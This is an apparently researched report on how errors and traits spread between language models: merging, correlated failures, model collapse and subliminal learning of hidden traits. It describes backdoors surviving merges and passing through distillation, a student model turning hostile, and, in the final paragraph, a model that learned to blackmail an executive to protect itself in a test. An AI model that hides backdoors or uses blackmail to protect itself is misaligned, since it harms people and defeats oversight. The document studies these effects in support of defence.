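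θ_merged = θ₀ + ½(θ_A − θ₀) + ½(θ_B − θ₀)

The merged model keeps in full anything in Larch that neither version changed, including a backdoor from pretraining. Merging halves any weight change that only one version made. If the contract version lost its refusals and the medical version kept them, the merged weights are halfway between the two, but the merged model's behaviour may not be, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The model may refuse nearly everything it should, or almost nothing.

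Arora and others reported in 2024 that merging a backdoored model with others can remove much of the backdoor. In the same year, Hammoud and others found that including one poorly aligned model in a merge can make the merged model unsafe. Merging dilutes protections in the same way as backdoors, so it can't be relied on to remove only the backdoors.

### Protections that survive

A robust image classifier can pass on its robustness, and simple mathematics shows why. Most classifiers have two parts: a large network g that turns a picture x into a list of features, and a small final layer w that turns the features into a score. Suppose that no permitted change δ to the picture can move the features by more than κ. Then

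|w·g(x + δ) − w·g(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · κ

If κ is 0.1 and the length of w is 5, an attacker can move the score by at most 0.5. Any picture whose score is more than 0.5 from the boundary between two labels therefore keeps its label. Adapting the classifier to a new task by replacing only the final layer leaves g, and so κ, unchanged.

Shafahi and others tested this approach in 2020 and found that new classifiers built on a robust network's features inherited its robustness. Retraining the whole network can destroy that robustness, because nothing keeps κ low unless the developer adds a penalty for changing the features. The developer has to choose between preserving robustness and fitting the new task more closely. At most, the inherited robustness covers the input changes that the original developer trained for.

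Larch has no equivalent of κ, because nobody has a good way to limit how an attacker may change a text. In language models, the protections that best survive fine-tuning keep information out of the weights. One is differential privacy, since no later step can recover what the model never learned. Another is filtering the pretraining data. In 2025, O'Brien and others removed text about biological threats from a model's pretraining data. The model then resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the subject, far more than models that had learned the subject and then received safety training could resist. But it could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

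Filtering can't generally replace refusals, because much of the knowledge used to answer dangerous requests is ordinary chemistry, biology or programming that the hospital needs Larch to know.

### When ten services fail together

Suppose that ten services each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same input is

0.01^10 = 10^(−20)

which will never happen in practice. If all ten use one model and every failure comes from it, they fail together on 1% of inputs. Real systems lie somewhere between, because each service also has faults of its own.

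| Source of the failures | Each service fails | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% | 9.6% | 10^(−18)% |
| Half from a shared model | 1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| All from a shared model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, and the rows differ in whether the failures happen together. With a shared model, fewer inputs cause any failures, but a patient whose notes cause one service to fail can't get a correct answer from another.

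Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
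|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Hugging Face, where the records were fuller, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher when two models shared an architecture and 6.6 points higher when they came from the same company. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they shared neither. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

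Some of this agreement is natural, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who make mistakes often choose them too. The measure also shows only which wrong answer the models choose, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so it can't be used to tell where real services would fall in the table of ten.

It does matter for the common practice of using one model to check another. Suppose the hospital compares Larch's answer with a second model's and calls a doctor if the two differ. At the rate found on Helm, this check would catch 40% of the cases in which both models were wrong, compared with 67% if they chose their wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues saw the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company.

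They also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank 60 real résumés and interviews the top quarter. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 firms choosing at random, the figure should fall to 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When the 20 firms used different language models, it was still around 20%.

A few of those applicants may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for any of the jobs. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, shared models had an advantage. Applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. The firms hired best when they all used the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to make the same mistakes. Each firm therefore has good reason to choose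 a model similar to the others', even though applicants whom those models wrongly reject then have nowhere else to apply.

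## Does training on AI-written text make later models worse?

Errors can also spread through the text that models write. If Larch writes an article with a wrong dose, a later model may learn that dose from it. When each model learns only from the previous model's output, such errors build up and rare facts disappear over several generations. The damage is much smaller when developers keep the original data, and carefully chosen synthetic data can even improve a model.

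### How much of the web is AI-written?

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) that about 10% of English-language web pages showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

The study took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots in the web archive Common Crawl. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and any page that scored at least 0.2 counted as AI text. The 10% figure therefore includes pages that people wrote and then had an AI edit heavily.

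The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. At that rate, up to a tenth of the pages it flagged in July 2026 could be false alarms. On a subset of 62,370 pages, it agreed with the same company's commercial detector 96% of the time. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would still agree on about 90% of them. Both detectors did, however, show a similar rise over time in the share of pages flagged.

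The 35% figure is less certain, because only 10–15% of pages state a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical. The Pew Research Center points out that a separate study using the Internet Archive also found a 35% share among newly published websites.

In 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages as AI-written but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so a developer looking for medical text can still find plenty that people wrote. The share of AI text in a training set could be higher or lower than on the web, since developers filter web pages and add books, code and older crawls.

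### How rare facts and variety disappear

Suppose that a fact appears on one page in 10,000 and a model trains on 10,000 random pages. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

A model that exactly matched the frequencies in its training data would then never state the fact, and a next model trained only on 10,000 pages written by this one couldn't learn it. The fact can be lost in any round, so it has disappeared in about 73% of such chains after five rounds and about 84% after ten.

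The fact's average share across all chains stays at one in 10,000, so in the 16% of chains that still have it after ten rounds, it appears on average about six times as often as it should. If the process continues long enough, each chain ends with a model that produces only one thing, though with a large training set this would take an enormous number of rounds.

The infant dose would be fairly safe from this kind of bad luck. If it started on about 40 pages and each round had the same number of pages, its chance of vanishing within ten rounds would be about 0.1%. But real models don't copy frequencies exactly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares the odds between any two words. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, so the less likely word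 appears once in 82 times. If the next model learns those frequencies and runs at the same temperature, the word appears once in 6,562 times.

Variety can shrink even when nothing disappears outright. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Fitting one by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. For a sample of n numbers with average x̄, the fitted variance is

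σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

and its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ², where σ² is the true variance. It is too small because x̄ is the centre of this particular sample, so the numbers lie closer to x̄ than to the true mean. If we draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to them and repeat, then after t rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)^t · σ².

With samples of 100, the curve loses 1% of its expected variance per round and about 63% over a hundred rounds.

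Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the fitted variance correct on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that it still shrinks to zero over repeated rounds. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Most chains of rounds shrink, while a few grow enough to keep the average up. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, one round of each leaves 0.75 of the original variance.

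### The experiment behind the debate

The same paper, published in *Nature*, brought the term "model collapse" to wide attention. It divides the process into an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. According to the paper, collapse can result from a sample that is too small, a model that is unable to represent the data, or a training method that fails to find the best weights.

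Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The model then generated a replacement for the whole dataset in pieces of 64 tokens. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated this for several generations.

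Later models did worse on real Wikipedia text, though they still learned part of the task. They produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some sentences that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the experimenters kept a random 10% of the original data in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

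One reason for caution is that the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This leaves out unusual wording in every round, so the experiment may overstate how much models would degrade with more varied output. The model was also very small by current standards, and in the harsher test no original data remained after the first round.

### Keeping the original data

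Developers don't normally delete their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping it makes a difference. They trained successive small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each one's output replaced the earlier data, but when they added the output to the earlier data instead, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

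The models that kept everything also had more data to learn from, so the experimenters ran a further test in which the replacement dataset grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. (The "real" stories in these experiments were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the tests measure loss relative to a starting dataset, whoever wrote it.)

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, however, keeping the data only slowed the decline. The later models still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

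The mathematics is easiest to see with an average. Suppose that the first batch of data has an average of m₁, which misses the truth by a random error e₁. A model learns m₁ and produces a second batch of the same size, whose average is m₁ + e₂ because sampling adds a new error. Pooling the two batches gives

m₂ = (m₁ + m₁ + e₂)/2 = m₁ + e₂/2.

The third batch centres on m₂ and makes up a third of the pool, so m₃ = m₂ + e₃/3. In general, round i adds an error of e_i/i. The errors are independent and equally large on average, so we can add their expected squares. The total after n rounds, compared with the first model's squared error, is

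1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended it to a large family of standard statistical models. The table compares several ways of choosing the data, with the first model's squared error set to 1.

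| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| Only the last model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Only the original data | 1 | 1 |
| The original data and new real data from every round | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The bound limits how large the error can get, but in this model the synthetic data do not help at all. A developer who ignored them would have an error of 1, and one who could collect new real data would do far better than by either using or ignoring the synthetic data.

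Actual web crawls contain a mixture of new human text and AI text. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analysed this case for averages. In their model, a fraction α of every new batch is synthetic, and nobody can tell which part. The squared error V after t rounds follows

V_t = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² · V_(t−1) + 1/t².

If the synthetic share of the data, α, is below one half, the error after t rounds eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/((1 − 2α)t). With 10% synthetic data, a developer would need 1.25 times as many rounds as with purely human data to reach the same accuracy, and with 35% about 3.3 times as many. Above one half, the error falls much more slowly. At 90%, halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by 32.

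Amin and colleagues also studied a simple classification task, finding the right cut-off on a line. When more than half of the new labels came from earlier models, a learner that chose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data could stop improving. Other methods could find the right rule at any level of contamination, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing they need.

### Can 1% of synthetic data stop progress?

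Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a result that seems to contradict all this. Suppose that a fraction p of the training examples follow a wrong rule, with weights w′, and the rest follow the true rule, with weights w. Given unlimited data, linear regression learns a blend of the two:

(1 − p)w + p·w′ = w + p(w′ − w).

The blend's squared error is p²c², where c² is the squared distance between the rules. With n examples, d weights and random noise of variance σ² in the labels, the total is roughly

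error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduces only the first part, so the error can't fall below p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong collapse, and give 1% synthetic data as an example of enough to cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this literature, puts the figure as low as 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so any fixed share has this effect.

However, a small share of synthetic data can have a tiny effect. If c² and σ² are both 1, then with 1% synthetic data the error can't fall below 0.0001, and this limit only matters above about 10,000 examples per model weight. At 10%, the limit is 0.01 and matters above about 100 examples per model weight. Giving synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. When real data are plentiful, the best weight for bad synthetic data is close to zero.

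Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic copies of them. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but these experiments didn't run far enough to show it. With only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones at first, but worse once the training set exceeded about 30 billion tokens.

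The bounded error and the strong collapse are compatible because the two theorems make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume the synthetic data come from a model fitted to the original data, so a larger original dataset makes them more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality of the synthetic data, measured by c, fixed regardless of how much data there is. Their formula would apply equally to inaccurate pages written by people, which have always been part of the web.

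### What counts as collapse?

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error, while others require the error to grow without limit. Still others define collapse as losing variety, losing rare content, producing invented content, or improving more slowly with more data. If the error rises by 64% and then stays there, the model has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

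Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and others, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this a collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that keeping earlier data prevents collapse.

Two kinds of failure can be confused even within a single theorem. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows without limit on average, and that the variance falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts a little further in each round, not because the variance shrinks.

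The result also depends on whether we divide by n − 1 or n. Each round adds about 1/n of the current variance to the expected squared distance that the mean has wandered. If we divide by n − 1, the expected variance stays the same and the total grows for ever. If we divide by n, the expected variance shrinks, and the total never exceeds

(σ²/n) · [1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + …] = σ².

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of all earlier data, though they still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. Two of them also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their conclusion isn't neutral, but the argument about deletion is strong.

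Other proofs show that the reassuring results need assumptions too. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs unusual families of distributions for which maximum likelihood can collapse after a single round. If a developer replaces the data each round, generating more may not help. In one example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where every fit has a small systematic error, the dataset has to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds to keep the model close to the truth, which means more than 100 times the original amount by the tenth round.

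### How much real data is enough?

In June 2026 the technology site Tom's Guide wrote that even tiny amounts of human data may keep AI from degrading itself (Caswell, 2026, *The internet is full of AI slop*). *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) gives the strongest result of this kind. It covers exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. In each round, the model trains on a mix of its own output and outside data. For some of these models, a single outside example per round is enough to prevent collapse, however many examples of its own output the model trains on.

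A single outside example can matter even among a billion, because with that many examples the random error in each round is also tiny. As the number of examples, M, grows, the random drift and the pull from the outside example both shrink and stay in balance.

Preventing collapse is a low standard, though. In the long run, the probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

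e^(−2m · D(q‖θ))

where D measures how far the model is from the outside source q. This is about as much uncertainty as there would be after estimating θ once from 2m real examples. With one outside example per round, the model keeps some variety but ends up knowing roughly what it could have learned from two examples. To be as accurate as a model trained on a million real examples, it would need about half a million in every round.

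Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior (a built-in preference for certain parameters) can prevent collapse without any outside data. However, the formula then no longer contains the original data, so the model's remaining variety reflects only the prior. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the theory assumes.

Developers also train on the output of other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source that doesn't change, such as a fixed collection of human text, is stable. A model will collapse if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source, and so will any model that keeps learning from it.

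Suppose that Larch's maker trains each new version on a library of books and on articles by the start-up's student model, while the student learns only from Larch. In this theory, neither model's error keeps growing, because information from the books reaches the student through Larch. But if a third company keeps retraining a model on its own output alone, and Larch's maker trains Larch on that model's articles too, both Larch's and the student's errors will grow despite the books. Like the books, an old model that nobody updates counts as a stable source, so the theory can rule out growing error but not a fixed mistake.

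### Which rare content will vanish?

Training a whole chain of models to find out what it will lose is expensive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, instead train many models for one generation each. They measure how each model's output depends on the number of rare examples it was trained on, and use this to calculate how those counts are likely to change over six generations. This gives the probability that the most typical examples of a rare group will fall below half their original share.

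They finalised their forecasts before running the full chains. For nine of ten methods tested on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The tenth method's behaviour changed from one generation to the next, and its forecasts were off by 16 points.

They also tested small pictures of clothing, in which bags were the rare group. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Distortions in the synthetic pictures had pushed other items into the bag category and blurred the real bags. Larch's maker could make a similar mistake by counting how many pages mention the metabolic disease, since that number might stay the same while the correct infant dose disappears from those pages.

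These training sets had only 128 examples per round in the main experiments. Nobody has shown that the method can predict which facts a large language model will lose.

### Filtering out AI text

One precaution is to find AI-written text and remove it before training. Xie and Hu's review covers watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that make a model's output easier to recognise. Watermarks only help if the model's maker adds them, and nobody can add them to articles that are already online. The review also covers keeping a high proportion of real data and changing the training method. It treats subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, as a separate problem.

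*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed to screen whole collections of text without knowing which model might have written them. Its score combines how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases run out, and how much several small language models differ in the probability they assign to the text. They usually differ more on human text. The filter compares each collection with text from before generative AI became common.

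Some human text also scores badly on such measurements. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so Myakala and colleagues had to set thresholds separately for each field. Their first method produced four times as many false alarms as intended. For Larch, a poorly set filter could remove the real medical pages that contain the infant dose and leave a fluent AI article that gives the wrong dose.

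In a small fine-tuning test, synthetic text caused no loss of accuracy, so the test couldn't show that removing it helped. Mistakenly removing human-written text as well risked making the model worse.

### Synthetic data on purpose

While some researchers looked for ways to keep AI text out of training data, developers were deliberately generating more of it. In 2023 Gunasekar and others at Microsoft trained a small coding model on filtered web code and about a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, and its performance was competitive with that of much larger models. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a general tool for producing such data. The paper cites Nvidia's use of synthetic personas, invented people whose characteristics match real statistics, to train its Nemotron models.

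Unlike in the experiments on collapse, a developer who deliberately uses synthetic text knows which text is synthetic, keeps the original data, and can prompt for variety. The text often comes from a stronger model than the one being trained. The developer can also have the stronger model rephrase a real web page, so that the facts come from the page and not from what the model learned in training, although rephrasing can still distort them.

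In 2025, Kang and others trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and AI-written text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as models trained only on ordinary web text. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on ordinary text. Training only on textbook-style text that an AI had written from scratch gave notably worse results on many subjects. These experiments covered only one generation, so they don't show what happens when a later model rephrases an earlier model's output.

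Checking the synthetic data can add information that the writer didn't have. Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, and that a checker accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the accepted solutions,

0.57/(0.57 + 0.04) ≈ 93%

are correct, so the next model can learn from much better examples than the first model usually produces. If the model solves only 5% of a harder set, the same checker leaves a collection in which just 33% of the solutions are correct. Rare and difficult material therefore needs a stricter checker than common material.

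Code and mathematics have good checkers because a computer can run a program or verify a proof, but a drug dose has to be compared with a reliable source. Larch's maker could have Larch rephrase each of the 40 pages that contain the infant dose ten times, giving Larch 2 up to 440 pages to learn from. This would preserve the dose far better than leaving its frequency to chance. But if an original page gives the wrong dose, its ten new versions will repeat the error, and a checker that only compares each version with its original will accept them.

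## Can later models pick up hidden traits from the models that wrote their data?

Even if Larch's maker checks every synthetic page for mistakes before training Larch 2, those pages may still change Larch 2 in ways unrelated to their subject. In 2025, Cloud and others showed that a language model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

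### The owl experiment

The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that users don't see) telling it that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.
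5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, did not show this increase. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

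In a more worrying version, the teacher model had become hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students. Hughes (2026) took the headline of a news report, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, from one such answer.

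The trait generally did not pass between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. The start-up's student model has its own weights, so it should be less at risk than the law firm's copy of Larch would be if the firm fine-tuned that copy on text Larch wrote.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and others also proved a theorem about this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T to acquire a trait. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on some other task. Let J be the matrix that shows how the outputs on that task respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, so the student's step is

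Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's step, Δ_T, whatever the data are about. Since Δ_T is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, the student's step can't weaken the trait.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Weight *a* sets the strength of the model's preference for owls, and the sum *a* + *b* determines the numbers it writes. Both weights start at 1 in the teacher and the student. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1.1 increases its sum from 2 to 2.1. The sum doesn't show which weight changed, so training the student to match 2.1 raises both of its weights to 1.05. The student's preference for owls is now slightly stronger, although its data contained only numbers.

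In a student model with different internals, the numbers might depend on 3*b* − *a*. Training it to match 2.1 would then raise *b* to 1.03 and lower *a* to 0.99, which would slightly weaken its preference for owls.

The theorem covers only one small step from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the same agreement after the student has moved, and real fine-tuning takes many steps. The theorem also doesn't determine how strong the trait will become, since Δ_S · Δ_T may be zero or tiny. In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights never changed, because its liking for owls came from its prompt.

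### A direction inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

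Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the student's learned vector to an untrained copy, the copy acquired the trait. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

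This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Steering failed to make the model prefer four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and subliminal learning failed for them too. The account explains why the base model matters as well. A steering vector changes unrelated output, such as which numbers the model writes, and these side effects differ between models.

Some of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animal without a teacher, by giving them lists of random numbers and choosing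 which numbers to leave out of the training loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe, so a filter can't simply use a fixed list of suspicious numbers.

### Which traits pass, and under what training

The effect is less dependable than the owl experiment suggests. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found in *Subliminal Steering* that a prompted teacher passed on its preference in only one of four models. Prompting also failed to pass on a more complicated idea, that AI is superior to humans. They got stronger results by applying a steering vector to the teacher instead.

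Students may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) give the example of a teacher that prefers emerald, whose student's preference for green grows more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations on open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, some other trait strengthened more than the teacher's own. With 30 traits, the figure would be about 97% by chance, so the teacher's trait came first much more often than it would by chance. But a developer who tests only for that trait could miss a closely related one.

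Useful abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. The paper reports that backdoors can pass too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. The generator then drew the student's preferred animal more often, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

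Subliminal learning can occur with full fine-tuning as well as with LoRA, which trains just a small set of additional weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, show why some researchers had concluded that it occurs only with LoRA. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that loved cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. With far more lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference.

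Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting training, as LoRA does, favours simple solutions, and that learning to "like cats" may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than making many separate adjustments. If so, customers face a trade-off, because LoRA may make a model more likely to pick up a hidden trait but also helps it keep what it already knows.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

If Larch's maker knew that Larch had a hidden bias, it could test Larch 2 for that bias, but a trait that nobody suspects is harder to test for.

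One approach looks for the instruction that best explains the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that if a teacher with prompt s* wrote the data, the average loss of the same model with another prompt s is

L(s) = H + D(p_s* ‖ p_s)

where H is a constant and D measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. D is zero when s is the original prompt, so no other prompt can fit better.

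Because trying every prompt is impossible, the SALVE method first learns a string of numerical inputs that fits the data, then asks the model to put this string into words, and searches for the wording with the lowest loss. On number lists written by Qwen2.5 7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven methods that didn't ask the model for a description named it in none of 20 runs. SALVE sometimes found the trait even when a student trained on the same data had not acquired it, so it can serve as a warning before training. The argument is weaker if the trait came from the teacher's own training, since there may then be no short prompt to recover.

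Other methods examine the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues report that their "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that never showed up in generated images.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several students. The same teacher writes data for different tasks, such as code and number lists, and each dataset fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while the skills should vary from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary, the estimated direction of the trait is

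û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄.

Suppose the trait adds 1 to each update on average, with a variance of 0.01, while a skill adds 5 on average, with a variance of 25. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.2 for the skill, so the result points mostly towards the trait. A developer can then strengthen this direction and read what the model writes, or remove it.

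In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the method recovered animal preferences without any labels, and removing the direction hardly affected task performance. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It can also fail if a trait is useful for the tasks or passes unevenly from one dataset to another.

### Can a developer block the transfer?

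Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) propose "liminal training" in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. This method penalises the student when its output probabilities drift from the base model's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first third of training, then gradually weakens. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and measured how much the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal increased.

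| Average change across the five models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal, after number lists | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Naming the animal, after worked maths solutions | +3.3 points | +0.85 points |
| Accuracy on maths problems | +23.0 points | +22.2 points |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. Gemma 3 4B kept about a third of the unwanted increase on the maths data, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of accuracy. Rewording the data and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable.

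These results seem to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that penalising changes to the model strengthened transfer. The two teams mostly used different penalties. Feng and colleagues penalised changes to the weights, and tested a penalty on outputs only when training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Both results can be right, but Larch's maker couldn't assume that keeping Larch 2 close to its base model would protect it from hidden traits.

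### Between model families

Using a teacher from a different model family than the student is a simpler precaution, and it prevents most of the trait transfer through number lists. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a run as a transfer if the student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

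| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, at least for models this small, but transfer without it is rare and weak.

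Ordinary text is riskier. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before it had been trained as an assistant and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had different starting weights. Flash picked up two of Pro's habits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and blackmailing an executive to protect itself in a fictional test. These habits largely disappeared when other companies' models answered the same prompts instead.

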